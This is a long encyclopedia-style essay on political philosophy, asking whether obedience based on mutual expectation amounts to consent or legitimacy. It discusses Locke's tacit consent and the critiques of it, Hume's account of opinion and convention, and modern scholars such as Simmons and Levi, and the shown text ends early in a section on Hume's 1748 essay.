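# Whether obedience based on mutual expectation amounts to consent or legitimacy

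## Compliance, consent and legitimacy: what the question asks

Political obligation is the moral duty, if there is one, to obey and support the government of one's own country. Legitimacy is a government's moral right to rule. Philosophers have argued about both since Plato, in whose *Crito* Socrates explains why he will not flee Athens to escape his death sentence. Since the seventeenth century the best-known theory has traced both to the consent of the governed. But many people obey a government mainly because they expect everyone else to obey it, and that expectation can sustain a government for centuries without anyone having agreed to anything. Philosophers disagree about whether obedience of this kind amounts to consent, gives a government a right to rule in some other way, or does neither.

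### One payment, five descriptions

A shopkeeper pays a tax on her premises every spring, though she thinks the tax is unfair and the spending wasteful. She pays because she expects the other shopkeepers to pay and the state to still exist next year, and she sees no point in refusing alone. If she came to believe that most shopkeepers on her street had stopped paying and that nobody would pursue them, she would stop too.

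Compliance is doing what a government demands, for whatever reason. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) wrote that the motives for obedience range from simple habit to "the most purely rational calculation of advantage".

She has probably also acquiesced, meaning that she has complied without resistance, though nobody asked for her agreement and she gave none. A neighbour who pays the same bill while organising a tax strike complies but does not acquiesce.

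She accepts the tax if she regards the arrangement as good enough to keep. She might, since people can grumble about a tax and still vote for the system it pays for. Her payment does not show whether she does.

Consent is an act by which a person knowingly and voluntarily gives another a right that the other did not have before. A patient who agrees to an operation makes permissible what would otherwise be an assault, and an immigrant who swears an oath of citizenship may similarly give a state rights over her. A person can also consent tacitly, by silence, inaction or conduct, so the shopkeeper's payment might count as consent. People have long disagreed about what else must be true for conduct to count as consent.

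Finally, she might recognise a right to rule, meaning that she believes, rightly or wrongly, that the government is morally entitled to tax her. She can believe this without having consented. For example, she might think the right comes from a fair election in which she voted for the losing side.

Writers on taxation sometimes conflate compliance with consent and legitimacy. Harrington (2021), in *Why Do People Pay Taxes*, treats paying tax as an act by which taxpayers recognise themselves as members of a polity and give "their consent to be governed". On this view, a gap between the tax people owe and the tax they pay becomes a problem of legitimacy. This does little harm as shorthand, but other social scientists give reasons to doubt that consent can be inferred directly from payment.

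In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, the political scientist Margaret Levi (2019) distinguishes three states of mind that can lead people to comply with a government. Someone who thinks her government untrustworthy and illegitimate complies only under coercion. Someone who thinks it trustworthy complies if she believes it will make free-riders, who enjoy what others pay for, comply too. Someone who thinks it both trustworthy and legitimate complies without coercion or any assurance about other people. The shopkeeper is not in this last group, because her payment depends on what she expects of the street. On Levi's scheme, then, payment based on mutual expectation is poor evidence even that the payer believes in the government's right, let alone that she conferred it. Levi admits that varying these conditions in an experiment would be overwhelmingly difficult, so the scheme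 is better read as a set of distinctions than as a finding.

The shopkeeper is not unusual. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, conclude from earlier research that fear of detection matters less to taxpayers than the belief that the state will catch and punish those who do not pay. *Contractual Compliance and the Federal Income Tax System* builds on a similar hypothesis, that Americans obey tax law to the extent that other citizens and public institutions meet their own obligations. According to the research review in *Voluntary Tax Compliance*, people who trust their government more are also generally more willing to pay. These reasons for paying do not by themselves amount to consent.

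### Equilibrium and common knowledge

Mutual expectation means that each person expects the others to act in a certain way and acts on that expectation. For example, when two drivers approach each other on a narrow lane, neither cares which side they keep to, as long as they pass safely. They do so if both keep to their right or both keep to their left, but they collide if one keeps right and the other left.

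Suppose two drivers each expect the other to keep right. Each then does best by keeping right, so the pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by departing from it alone. Keeping left, as drivers do in Britain, is also an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to many drivers. If a share *p* of the oncoming traffic keeps right, a driver who keeps right conflicts with an oncoming driver with probability 1 − *p*, and one who keeps left does so with probability *p*. She should therefore keep right whenever *p* is above one half.

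Driving on the right is a standard example of a convention, which is roughly a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it and prefer to follow it if others do. The philosopher David Lewis gave an exact definition in 1969. People don't need to have met and agreed on a convention, since social conventions "can arise and persist without overt convening" (*Convention*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007).

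The tax has a similar structure, except that a taxpayer who departs alone may keep the money, whereas a driver who departs alone crashes. Payment is an equilibrium only because the state can punish evasion, and it can do that only while most people pay. Suppose the tax is 1,000 and an evader who gets caught pays 3,000 in all. While nearly everyone pays, the tax office can catch half of the few evaders, so evasion costs 1,500 on average and the shopkeeper pays. If most of the country stopped paying, the office might catch one evader in ten. Evasion would then cost 300 on average, and she would keep her money. General payment and general refusal are therefore both equilibria, and her choice in either case does not depend on whether she thinks the government has a right to tax her.

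When people obey because they expect others to, it often matters what they know about one another's knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student already knows this, but each may think she is the only one. Then one of them says it aloud. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, and that they know she knows.

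Lewis used traffic conventions as one of his examples, as van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Verbrugge recall in *Common Knowledge and Common Belief*. A driver keeps right because she expects the oncoming driver to keep right. He will do so only if he expects her to keep right, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. If it is common knowledge that people here drive on the right, all these expectations hold at once.

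General obedience to a government is weak evidence of general support, because most of a population may despise a regime and still obey it if each person supposes that she is nearly alone. Levi, citing Timur Kuran, remarks that a regime's perceived legitimacy becomes apparent only when people are overturning it.

### The right to rule and the belief in it

Weber distinguished obeying a ruler from believing that the ruler is legitimate. He argued that habit, affection and self-interest are not a reliable basis for rule, so rulers also try to cultivate a belief in their legitimacy. People may hold that belief because the ruler took office under legal rules, because tradition makes the office sacred, or because the leader seems to have extraordinary personal gifts, which Weber called charisma. But he acknowledged that subjects may fake loyalty for gain, or submit out of weakness because they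 have no acceptable alternative.

He was concerned with how followers regarded a leader, not with whether their belief was true. His list of charismatic leaders includes a religious founder who he thought might have been "a very sophisticated type of deliberate swindler", and he treats the man on the same level as heroes and saviours.

Belief in legitimacy means that people think their government has a right to rule, whether or not it does. Social scientists often call this belief "legitimacy", which causes a good deal of confusion. Levi and colleagues say explicitly that legitimacy in their sense implies only that the populace acquiesces in the exercise of power, not that anyone will use the power well. They measured it by people's willingness to obey the police, the courts and the tax department, using a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries. They distinguished this sense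 of obligation from actual compliance, on which, as Levi later noted, they had no data. We can learn from such answers how easily a government will govern, but not whether it has a right to.

In *Political Obligation and Authority*, the American philosopher A. John Simmons describes legitimacy in the moral sense as a right to make law for the people in a territory, within tolerable moral limits, and to enforce that law with threats and sanctions. On the dominant philosophical view, it is also a right to their obedience. If so, legitimacy and political obligation are the same relation, in which the state has a claim to obedience and its subjects owe that obedience.

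Some philosophers separate the justified use of force from the duty to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* gives the example of an army that occupies a territory as the result of a just war. The occupiers may be morally justified in coercing the inhabitants, while the inhabitants have no duty to obey and may even be justified in trying to escape. So showing that a government may use force does not by itself show that anyone must obey it, and some of the disagreement about legitimacy arises because writers have different rights in mind.

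A political obligation is a moral duty to do what the law requires because the law requires it, and people usually suppose that they owe it to their own state in particular. It differs from a legal obligation, which many legal philosophers treat as a matter of social fact, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) explains. One can report that a tyrant's subjects have a legal obligation to pay his taxes without implying that they ought to pay. Political obligation also differs from prudential reasons, such as fear of a fine, and from moral duties that hold regardless of the law, such as the duty not to murder. The shopkeeper certainly has a legal obligation and a prudential reason to pay her tax. The question of political obligation is whether she would still do wrong by evading it if she could do so in perfect safety.

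### Why explaining obedience does not justify it

A gang might also collect protection money from every shop on the street. Each shopkeeper would pay because she expects the others to pay and expects the gang to be there next year. These expectations would fully explain the payments, in the same way that expectations explain why people pay the tax. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that the gang has a right to the money. If the government does have such a right, something besides these expectations must give it that right.

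Feeling obligated to obey does not make people obligated. Simmons gives the example of a brainwashed political prisoner who comes to feel bound in just the ways his tormentors insisted on, though he has no such obligation. He makes the same objection to theories that call a state legitimate because its subjects approve of it, since a state could then strengthen its right to rule by misleading or indoctrinating them. This objection seems decisive against treating belief in legitimacy as legitimacy itself.

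This argument is less decisive against theories that give belief a smaller part. The political theorist David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), holds that power is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs, and not merely because they believe it is legitimate. This standard requires more than counting believers, though a ruler who shapes people's beliefs can still influence whether it is met. Allen Buchanan starts from the practical value of agreement, since an institution works more efficiently when people converge on public standards for respecting it. But as Maffettone and Ulas explain in *Legitimacy, Metacoordination and Context-Dependence* (2019), Buchanan also requires the social practice that produces this convergence to be morally defensible.

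An explanation of why people obey a government can justify their obedience only with the help of a moral premise. Thomas Hobbes's premise was that any power able to keep order and secure general obedience deserves that obedience. If he is right, the shared expectation that a government will stay in power is most of what is needed to establish its right to rule. A defender of the government who rejects this premise must find another.

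### Three questions and the main answers

Philosophers disagree about whether compliance that rests on mutual expectation expresses consent. Some hold that a person who stays in a country and enjoys its protection has tacitly consented, even if she denies it. Others argue that consent requires a genuine choice, which most subjects never had. Still others hold that people who live as one political society commit themselves together, and that this commitment binds them even though nobody made a contract.

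Even if such compliance is not consent, it might still ground legitimacy. One argument is that people have reason enough to obey because general obedience makes peace and order possible. Simmons (2019), in *Obligation, political*, lists other arguments that do not rely on consent. Citizens may owe obedience in return for benefits they have received, because membership of a political community carries duties, or because their institutions are morally good enough to deserve support. Sceptics deny that any of these arguments succeeds. The best-known sceptics, the philosophical anarchists, hold that existing states lack a moral right to obedience, which need not mean that anyone should overthrow them.

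Does it matter how the expectations came about? Conquest, fraud and slow habit have all produced them, and AI may give someone a new way to change them deliberately. On one view, origins are irrelevant, and a government's right to rule depends on what it does for people now. On another, that right depends on how it was acquired, so later obedience alone cannot make up for force or deceit at the start. A third view is that legitimacy depends on whether people would now keep complying if they knew where their expectations of one another had come from.

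## Locke's tacit consent, 1689

The idea that people can consent to a government just by living under it owes most of its influence to the English philosopher John Locke. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke argued that no government has authority over anyone who has not consented to it. He also thought that people living under a decent government generally have to obey it. To reconcile these views, he argued that people who had never expressly consented did so tacitly, through ordinary acts such as owning a field or using a road.

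### Why Locke needs consent

Locke starts from the claim that people are by nature "free, equal, and independent". Nobody is born with a right to rule anyone else, so he concludes in section 95 that a person can come under political power only by consenting to it. People do this by agreeing with others to form a community that will protect their lives and property. Those who don't join keep the liberty they had before.

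Everyone who joins the community accepts that the majority will decide for the whole, because a community that needed every member's approval could hardly act. A citizen who opposed a tax may still owe it, since she agreed earlier to be bound by majority decisions. But the majority has no authority over someone who never joined.

This is a problem for everyone born after the founding. Locke argues in section 116 that a father's promise binds only the father, and that his grown son is as free as he was. He is replying to opponents who held that our ancestors gave up their liberty and bound their descendants too. In section 118 he imagines an English couple who have a child in France. The child is not a subject of the French king, since the parents may take it away and raise it as they please. It is not a subject of the English king either, since it needs permission to enjoy an English subject's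 privileges. Locke concludes that children are born subjects of no government and choose one when they grow up.

Locke never says outright how few adults consent in words. But he admits in section 117 that people "take no notice" of their consent, because they give it one at a time as they come of age, and so suppose they are subjects by nature. As Mack points out in *The Obligation to Obey Legislation and Its Radical Limits*, the typical subject of William and Mary, whom the revolution had put on the throne, never saw a contract to sign. If such people have consented, they must have done so tacitly.

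### What counts as tacit consent, and how far it binds

In section 119 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argues that anyone who has possessions in a country, or enjoys any part of it, thereby gives tacit consent to its government. This applies whether he owns land that will pass to his heirs for ever, lodges somewhere for a week, or is "barely travelling freely on the highway". In effect, Locke says, simply being inside a government's territory is enough. On this view, a Dutch merchant who spends a week at a London inn has consented to obey English law, and so has a vagrant sleeping outside.

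While they are in the country, all these people must obey its laws as fully as anyone else. The traveller's obligation ends at the border and the lodger's ends when he goes home, but a landowner's may last for life if he stays on his land.

In section 120, Locke explains why land carries this condition. People formed the commonwealth to secure their property, so he thinks they would have contradicted themselves by leaving their land outside its laws. They placed the land under its jurisdiction permanently, and whoever later inherits, buys or receives a piece of it takes it on those terms. An heir can refuse the land, but he cannot keep it and remove it from the commonwealth's jurisdiction.

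Locke writes in section 121 that a landowner's obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment" of his land. If he has given only tacit consent, he may therefore sell the land, which stays under the same government, and join another commonwealth or help found a new one in some empty part of the world. Someone who has expressly consented remains a subject for life, unless the government dissolves or some public act ends his membership.

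In section 122, Locke adds that only an express promise makes a person a member of a country's society. Living quietly under its laws and enjoying its protection is not enough. A guest who stays with a family for a while must follow the rules of the house, but he does not permanently become the householder's subject. Foreigners can similarly spend their whole lives in a country, with a duty in conscience to obey its government, without becoming members.

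Locke does not explain what an express promise looks like. Russell (1986), in *Locke on Express and Tacit Consent*, argues that Locke meant consent in words, spoken or written. Hobbes had used "express" in this way, and so had the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf, though Pufendorf also counted a nod. Locke's readers would have known both writers. Russell concedes that it remains unclear when people were supposed to give this consent, but he finds plausible the suggestion that Locke was thinking of the oaths of allegiance that some people in seventeenth-century England had to swear.

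If this is right, an English person who never swore an oath has the same standing in England as a resident foreigner: she must obey the law and she may emigrate. Russell accepts this consequence, and it seems to follow from section 122. But it fits badly with section 117, where people born under a government become members by a consent that nobody notices. That consent is surely not an oath, since people would have noticed one.

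Russell finds a similar inconsistency about land. In sections 116 and 117, a son can inherit his father's estate only by becoming a member of the society, which takes express consent. In sections 120 and 121, he needs only tacit consent, like any buyer, and can sell the land and leave. Russell would reject the stricter rule as a mistake, because the weaker one already prevents heirs from seceding. On his reading, owning land is Locke's model case of tacit consent. It is a much better case than mere presence, because accepting a farm is at least an act, and one a person could have declined.

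### Why presence gives every government consent

If presence in a government's territory counts as consent, then every government has the consent of everyone it rules, including the worst tyrannies. Consent theory was meant to separate legitimate governments from illegitimate ones, but on this view they are all legitimate. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, explains how consent theorists got into this position. They held that a government is legitimate only if all its citizens consent, so they needed a sign of consent that all the citizens of at least some states had given. They settled on residence, a sign that all the citizens of all states give.

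Locke could not accept this result. He thought that many regimes had begun in conquest or usurpation and therefore had no authority. He also thought that nobody can consent to another person's absolute and arbitrary power, because nobody has such power over his own life to give away. The duty in section 122 falls only on people who are not in a state of war with the government, and Locke later says that rulers who try to enslave their people put themselves at war with them. The subjects of a tyrant therefore have no duty to obey him. But they own land, rent rooms and use roads just as the subjects of a good king do, so the difference in duty comes entirely from how the two rulers behave.

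It is also hard to see how presence could create an obligation. In Mack's example, Bea visits Abe at home and takes off all her clothes, and Abe tells her to get dressed or leave. He may set this condition because he owns the house, and he doesn't need Bea's agreement. Similarly, a government that already has rights over its territory can set terms for anyone who stays there, whether or not they consent. But those rights came from landowners who died long ago. So people today would owe obedience because of a compact their ancestors made, which Locke denied in section 118.

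If instead the government has no prior right over the territory, staying where one was born seems a strange way to give it one. The gang that collects protection money on the shopkeeper's street could likewise claim that everyone who keeps a shop open there has consented. Leaving may also not be a real option. Hume later pressed this objection with the example of a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, and modern defenders of consent by residence have tried to answer it.

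### Pitkin's reading and Simmons's answer

In *Obligation and Consent—I* (1965), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argues that Locke did not really rely on personal consent. She asks why he stresses consent so heavily if almost anything a person does will count as giving it. Her answer is that the people who live in a country consent only to the terms on which its founders set up the government. Those terms were limited, because the founders could not hand over powers they did not have. She thinks only one set of terms was possible, and that we can work out what it was without knowing whether the founders ever met. On her reading, whether subjects must obey their government depends only on whether it keeps to those terms.

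On this reading, a person's actual consent makes no difference. In *Obligation and Consent*, Pitkin (1966) calls this doctrine hypothetical consent. What matters is "whether the government is such that you ought to consent to it".

Pitkin supports the doctrine with a point about language. To call an authority legitimate is normally to imply that its subjects ought to obey it, so nobody needs a further reason to obey a legitimate government. Critics accused her of deriving real people's duties from the meaning of a word. Fossen (2014), in *The grammar of political obligation*, replies that they misread her, because she said openly that knowing what "legitimate authority" means does not enable us to distinguish it from mere coercion in practice. This defence seems fair, but it also means that the point about language cannot help the shopkeeper find out whether her own government is legitimate.

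Simmons thinks Pitkin misread Locke. Locke appears to hold that residents consent even to bad governments, that nobody has an obligation to obey a bad government, and that political obligation comes from consent. Pitkin found these claims inconsistent, so she gave up the idea that obligation comes from consent. But the three claims are consistent if consent is necessary but not sufficient for political obligation.

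Suppose a man promises to help a friend commit a murder, and also promises to give him half of this year's income. Simmons holds that both are real promises, but that only the promise of money binds. The man owes the money because he promised it, not because giving a friend money is morally acceptable. The wickedness of murder stops the other promise from binding. In the same way, a tyrant's wickedness might stop his subjects' consent from binding them, while under a good government consent would still be the source of the obligation.

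This answer saves Locke from contradiction, and it fits his claim that no one can bind himself to an arbitrary ruler by any compact. Section 119 is hard to reconcile with it, because Locke writes there as if tacit consent were enough to oblige. Simmons suggests that Locke had good governments in mind, or was briefly careless. Unlike Pitkin's reading, the answer also uses consent to explain which government a person must obey. If presence counts as consent, it explains why a person in London has to obey only English law, even if England and France are equally well governed and so equally deserving of consent.

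Still, the comparison with promises makes tacit consent look more voluntary than it is. The man could have kept his money by promising nothing, but everyone has to live somewhere. If presence always counts as consent, then every resident of a country has consented, and whether they have to obey depends only on how the government behaves. Simmons admits that it is hard not to be suspicious of a theory in which consent becomes whatever is needed to obligate everyone under a good government.

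Simmons argues that Locke confused consent with acts that may bind a person as if he had consented. Someone who joins a game of baseball may have to accept the umpire's decisions, though he never agreed to, because he is taking advantage of an established scheme. Locke's traveller benefits from police, an army and the rule of law as well as the road, and he may owe something in return. Simmons points out that this obligation would rest on fairness or gratitude, regardless of whether the traveller meant to consent.

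Mack suggests another way Locke could do without consent. Everyone has a natural duty to respect other people's lives, liberty and property, so laws that spell out and protect these rights bind people whether or not they have consented. But Mack does not think this argument works for taxes. Suppose Cici stops Dee from robbing Bea and then sends Bea a bill. Bea does not have to pay for a service she never ordered. If Mack is right, the shopkeeper must obey the law against theft in any case, but she owes her tax only if she has agreed to it.

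### Weaker notions of consent

In some passages Locke requires very little for consent. In section 110 of the *Second Treatise of Government* he describes early families in which the father's authority passed to his eldest son. The arrangement was easy and offended nobody, so "every one acquiesced", until time seemed to have turned it into a right of succession. This looks much more like habit than agreement. *Two Concepts of Consent in Locke's Political Theory* (Layman, 2016) discusses a similar passage, in which children give way to their father's government by a "scarce avoidable consent" and fathers become kings without anyone noticing. Layman says such consent is neither voluntary nor informed. But if Locke insisted on a voluntary and informed choice, almost nobody would have political obligations.

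Layman thinks Locke also had a better idea, which Layman calls participatory consent. When people govern themselves together, their activity can be consensual without a separate, earlier act of agreement. On this view, consent matters because people who take no part in their own government live under someone else's arbitrary power. This account of political freedom is attractive, but it helps less with people who merely comply, since the shopkeeper can pay her tax every year without taking part in any decision about it.

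Another approach treats presence as evidence of consent. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke in legal terms and takes tacit consent to be a reasonable but rebuttable presumption that a person has actually consented. Courts often use such presumptions. They may presume, for example, that a properly posted letter arrived unless someone shows that it did not. Similarly, a resident who could show that she had never consented would presumably escape the obligation.

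Locke's wording gives this reading some support. In section 119 he asks when a man "shall be looked on to have consented", which is a question about what others may assume. But he answers that whoever enjoys any part of the country "doth thereby give" consent, as if the enjoyment were itself the consent and not a sign of it. Pufendorf, whose work Locke used and admired, is closer to Davis. In a passage that Russell quotes, Pufendorf allows people to infer consent from circumstances only when all of them support the inference, since it would be very hard to bind someone on a slight hint of agreement.

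Davis also holds that people give express consent chiefly by seeking to vote, which would give Locke far more express consenters than oaths could. Simmons had already objected that the average person probably registers and votes with no intention of consenting to anything. It would also be odd if registering to vote made someone a subject for life, as express consent does in section 121. Davis concedes that Locke's theory, on this reading, fails all four tests that philosophers commonly apply to theories of political obligation, but he finds the theory plausible enough to conclude that the tests are too strict.

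Courts can presume that a posted letter arrived because most posted letters do. Presence would similarly support a presumption of consent if people who did not consent usually left or protested. But someone who stays because moving is expensive, and obeys because everyone else does, behaves just like someone who has consented. Where most people obey for such reasons, their presence is very weak evidence that any one of them has consented.

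## Hume's explanation of obedience by opinion and convention, 1739 to 1741

Locke asked what could give a government a right to obedience, and then looked for signs that people had granted it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume began by asking why people obey at all. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, published in 1739 and 1740, and in an essay of 1741, he answered that people obey because of what they believe about their government and about one another, and that they can believe these things without having agreed to anything.

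### Why the few can rule the many

Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, finds nothing more surprising than "the easiness with which the many are governed by the few". Subjects always outnumber their rulers and could overpower them, so rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". He thinks this is as true of military despotisms as of free states. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", whatever they thought of him, but he needed soldiers to do it, the Mamluks (an army of slave soldiers) in Egypt or the Praetorian Guard in Rome. He had to lead these men "by their opinion", since he could not fight them all himself.

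A government can therefore be secure even if most of its subjects think badly of it, as long as those with weapons think well of it. *Of the First Principles of Government* discusses government in general, but *Convention and constitutionalism in David Hume's History of England* finds a similar view in Hume's later historical work. On that reading, a constitution depends less on the institutions set out in a document than on how officials and the population regard law and authority.

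Hume distinguishes three opinions that support governments. The first, the opinion of public interest, is that government in general benefits people and that their own government is as good as any other that "could easily be settled". The shopkeeper could hold this opinion while grumbling about her tax, because she only has to think that a better government would be hard to set up. How hard it would be depends partly on whether other people would support it.

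The second kind of opinion is that of a right to power, or belief in legitimacy. Hume thinks it comes mainly from a government's age, since people grow attached to their ancient government and will give their lives and money to defend it. The third is the opinion of a right to property. Hume thinks other writers exaggerate its importance. A rich class with no share in power under the original constitution may stay powerless for ages, and the public would probably not support its members if they tried to seize power. But if the constitution gives a rich class even a small share, that class can gradually gain more, as the House of Commons did in England.

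Fear, affection and the hope of reward also keep people obedient, but Hume calls them secondary because they work only when a ruler already has authority. Few people look for favours from a stranger unless they expect him to hold office, and a wise man has little influence on the public until he has a public position. A tyrant's own strength "can reach but a small way", and any further power must rest "either on our own opinion, or on the presumed opinion of others".

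Suppose a tyrant orders a baker to hand over his bread. The baker is stronger than the tyrant, but he complies because he expects soldiers to come if he refuses. Each soldier would come because he expects the others to arrest him if he stays behind, so obedience here rests on mutual expectation.

Hume concludes that fear cannot support a government unless some people first hold one of the three opinions. This seems too strong. If every soldier privately despises the tyrant but assumes that his comrades are loyal, each has good reason to fear the rest. Each might even know that the others obey only out of fear, and still expect them to obey. Hume's argument is more convincing as an account of how a tyrant's power begins, because soldiers would be unlikely to start expecting one another to obey a man who had no claim on them and nothing to offer.

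### Two men in a boat

The *Treatise* explains how such expectations can arise without an agreement. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume argues that other people can take our food, tools and clothes and use them as well as we can, whereas they can't take away the satisfactions of our minds and gain nothing usable by injuring our bodies. There are also never enough possessions for everyone, and people are more generous to family and friends than to strangers. Without some rule, quarrels over goods would therefore make society impossible.

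You and I would each gain from leaving the other's goods alone if the other did the same. When this common interest is "mutually express'd, and is known to both", each of us acts on it, and we have a convention. Hume compares us to two men rowing a boat, who pull together "tho' they have never given promises to each other". Each man rows because he expects the other to row too, and would have no reason to go on if he expected the other to stop.

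Hume sometimes calls a convention an "agreement", but he denies that it is a promise, because a promise binds people only where a practice of making and keeping promises already exists, and that practice is itself a convention. Conventions can develop slowly, as experience teaches people what happens when they break a rule and makes them more confident that others will keep it. Hume thinks this is how languages developed and how gold and silver became money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his was the first systematic analysis of social convention, and philosophers did not return to the subject until Lewis.

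Locke held that people have rights first and then give up some of them by consenting. Hume reverses this order, arguing that nobody could have an idea of property, right or obligation before a convention about possessions existed. If he is correct, consent cannot be the ultimate source of political rights, because people could not transfer rights until conventions had created some.

The boat example fits a large society less well. A rower who stops sees the boat slow down at once, but a thief in a city of strangers gains immediately, while the damage to public order is distant and spread over everyone. In Hume's view, people therefore invented government to make themselves keep rules they already had an interest in keeping.

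### How allegiance outgrows promises

In *Of the source of allegiance*, Hume accepts that allegiance, his word for political obligation, probably began with promises. He thinks small societies could live without a government for a long time because their members owned little worth stealing. War taught them to follow a leader. He cites American tribes whose captains had some authority during war and lost it when peace returned. Once people had grown richer and quarrelled more, they would naturally have met, chosen magistrates and promised to obey them. In *The State Without Sovereignty*, Sagar remarks that Hume believed in a historical original contract more thoroughly than Locke did.

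But as people came to see the advantages of government, Hume argues, allegiance "takes root of itself". We keep promises because people could not otherwise trust one another in everyday business, and we obey magistrates because a large society could not otherwise keep order. Both practices are conventions, and each serves a general interest that everyone can recognise. So it is pointless to base the duty to obey on the duty to keep promises, since general interest supports both directly. A large society would need government even if nobody had ever made a promise.

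Hume calls this interest in obeying a natural obligation, and he also explains how people come to feel a moral one. A man who could profit from a rebellion may overlook the harm it would do. When someone else rebels, he isn't tempted, so he sees the harm clearly and disapproves. He shares the public's interest through sympathy and comes to regard disloyalty as a vice. Education and "the artifice of politicians" strengthen this feeling, and Hume is not surprised that politicians work hard at it, since they have so much to gain.

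Hume also rejects tacit consent, which Locke thought people could give without noticing. He argues that consent requires an act of will, which nobody can perform unawares. He says that most people, if asked whether they had ever consented to their rulers, would find the question strange and reply that they were born to obey. He adds that no rebel defends himself by saying that he made war on his king as soon as he grew up and so never had time to consent. Hume developed this criticism in "Of the Original Contract" (1748).

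### Whom to obey

People who agree that they need a government may still disagree about who should run it. *Of the objects of allegiance* argues that they cannot settle this by asking which ruler would serve them best. Private interests differ, and people disagree about what the public interest requires, so trying would end in "endless confusion". They follow general rules instead, even though the rules will not always pick the best candidate. Once a promise no longer settles the matter, Hume thinks five things can give a ruler a title to rule: long possession, present possession, conquest, succession and positive law (law made by a legislature).

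According to Hume, long possession supports almost every established government. Nearly all of them began in usurpation or rebellion, he writes, and "Time alone gives solidity to their right". He thinks even a century is hardly enough to remove every doubt about a new government. But a ruler who already has a title can extend his power much faster. The kings of France had been absolute for only about two reigns, yet Frenchmen already thought it absurd to talk of their own liberties.

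Hume holds that where no government has lasted long, present possession of power is enough to give a ruler the right to govern. Roman emperors won and kept their power by force, and he argues that we must either accept that they had some right to it or say that for centuries nobody in the known world owed any government allegiance. He knows that nobody would reason this way about private property, since thieves could then keep what they stole, which would encourage theft. But removing a ruler usually causes bloodshed, so the public interest favours leaving the current one in power.

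This gives Hume a partial answer to the example of the protection gang. The gang has no right to the money because a government with an older title already exists. But if the gang drove the government out, ruled the town alone and kept the peace, Hume would probably have to say that it had begun to acquire a right to rule.

Hume treats conquest much like present possession, except that people admire conquerors and hate usurpers. He says a nation needs a fixed rule of succession, but any fixed rule would serve its interest equally well, just as either side of the road will do if everyone drives on the same one. When a king dies, people settle on his son because their imagination already connects him with the throne. Positive law can also fix the succession, but a legislature gets its authority from one of the other titles. If it suddenly replaced an ancient constitution, few subjects would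 feel obliged to accept the change unless it clearly served the public good.

Hume argues that a ruler's title can even improve after the ruler's death. William of Orange replaced James II in the revolution of 1688, and many people disputed his right to the throne. Hume says that nobody should doubt it by his own time, since three later monarchs have ruled on the same title. He remarks that "princes often seem to acquire a right from their successors". He admits that this may look unreasonable, but explains that people connect rulers of the same line in their minds.

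### When subjects may resist

Locke's followers held that tyranny releases subjects from a conditional promise to obey. In *Of the measures of allegiance*, Hume accepts their conclusion but bases it on interest rather than a promise. People submit to government for security and protection, so when a ruler becomes intolerably oppressive, they no longer have an interest in obeying, and their natural obligation ends.

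The moral obligation is harder to remove, because people tend to keep following general rules after the original reasons for them are gone. They might therefore feel bound in conscience to obey a tyrant. Hume replies that everyone knows rulers are as selfish and violent as other people, and that history is full of tyrants, so we also have a general rule that allows resistance in extreme cases. He says nobody blames those who took up arms against Nero.

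Hume still thinks obedience is the normal rule, and that neither law nor philosophy can determine in advance when resistance becomes lawful. He allows more resistance in a mixed constitution such as Britain's, where power is divided between king and parliament. Each part may defend its share, even against a king whose measures are not in themselves very harmful.

### What opinion can justify

The American Declaration of Independence asserts that governments derive their just powers from "the Consent of the Governed". Klein (2026), in *The Preamble in Hume's View*, argues that Hume would have objected. For Hume, Klein writes, convention rather than consent "underwrites a perception of legitimacy". Klein considers talk of consent inaccurate, and also dangerous because people can easily drop or reinterpret the terms of an imaginary contract. He recommends words such as "acquiescence" to describe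 how citizens behave towards their rulers.

Klein is writing about the perception of legitimacy, and he says that a government's powers come from convention whether it uses them justly or unjustly. This is a good account of how governments keep their power, but it leaves open whether they have a right to it.

Sagar attributes a bolder view to Hume, that a government has authority if people in general judge that it does. He bases this on the *Treatise*, where Hume traces moral distinctions to human feelings of approval and disapproval, and calls popular opinion on the duty to obey "in a great measure, infallible". Because this reading makes belief in legitimacy enough for legitimacy, Simmons's example of the brainwashed prisoner becomes a serious problem. Sagar admits that Hume gives no way to identify beliefs that a government has produced by manipulation or intimidation. He thinks a modern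 follower of Hume needs one, and points to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who required that a belief in a regime's legitimacy not be produced by the power it is supposed to justify.

Edmundson (2025), in *Hume's Critique*, puts more weight on benefit. He takes Hume to justify government directly, on the ground that a secure and prosperous society needs it. This fits Hume's view that imitation and custom cannot explain obedience by themselves, because something must have led the first people to obey before anyone could imitate them. Hume says this was the public interest, and that the duty to obey ends when obedience no longer serves it. On this reading, shared expectations settle which government people should obey, but people have a duty to obey it only because it benefits them.

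Even so, a benefit that depends on general obedience does not obviously give each person a reason to obey. Sagar concedes that the argument has little force for someone who could evade a duty undetected without bringing the government down. He thinks Hume would answer that she should obey so that she can approve of herself. But the shopkeeper thinks her tax is unfair, so she might evade it without thinking worse of herself.

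## Hume's arguments against the original contract, 1748

In the *Treatise*, Hume had argued that people can owe allegiance without having promised it. He returned to the subject in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) because both British parties of his time defended their politics with a theory of government. The Tories traced the king's power to God, which made resistance close to sacrilege. The Whigs traced it to an original contract, under which subjects could resist a king who abused the power they had entrusted to him. Hume briefly answers the Tories that if God gives kings their power because everything happens according to his plan, then a constable or a pirate holds his power from God too.

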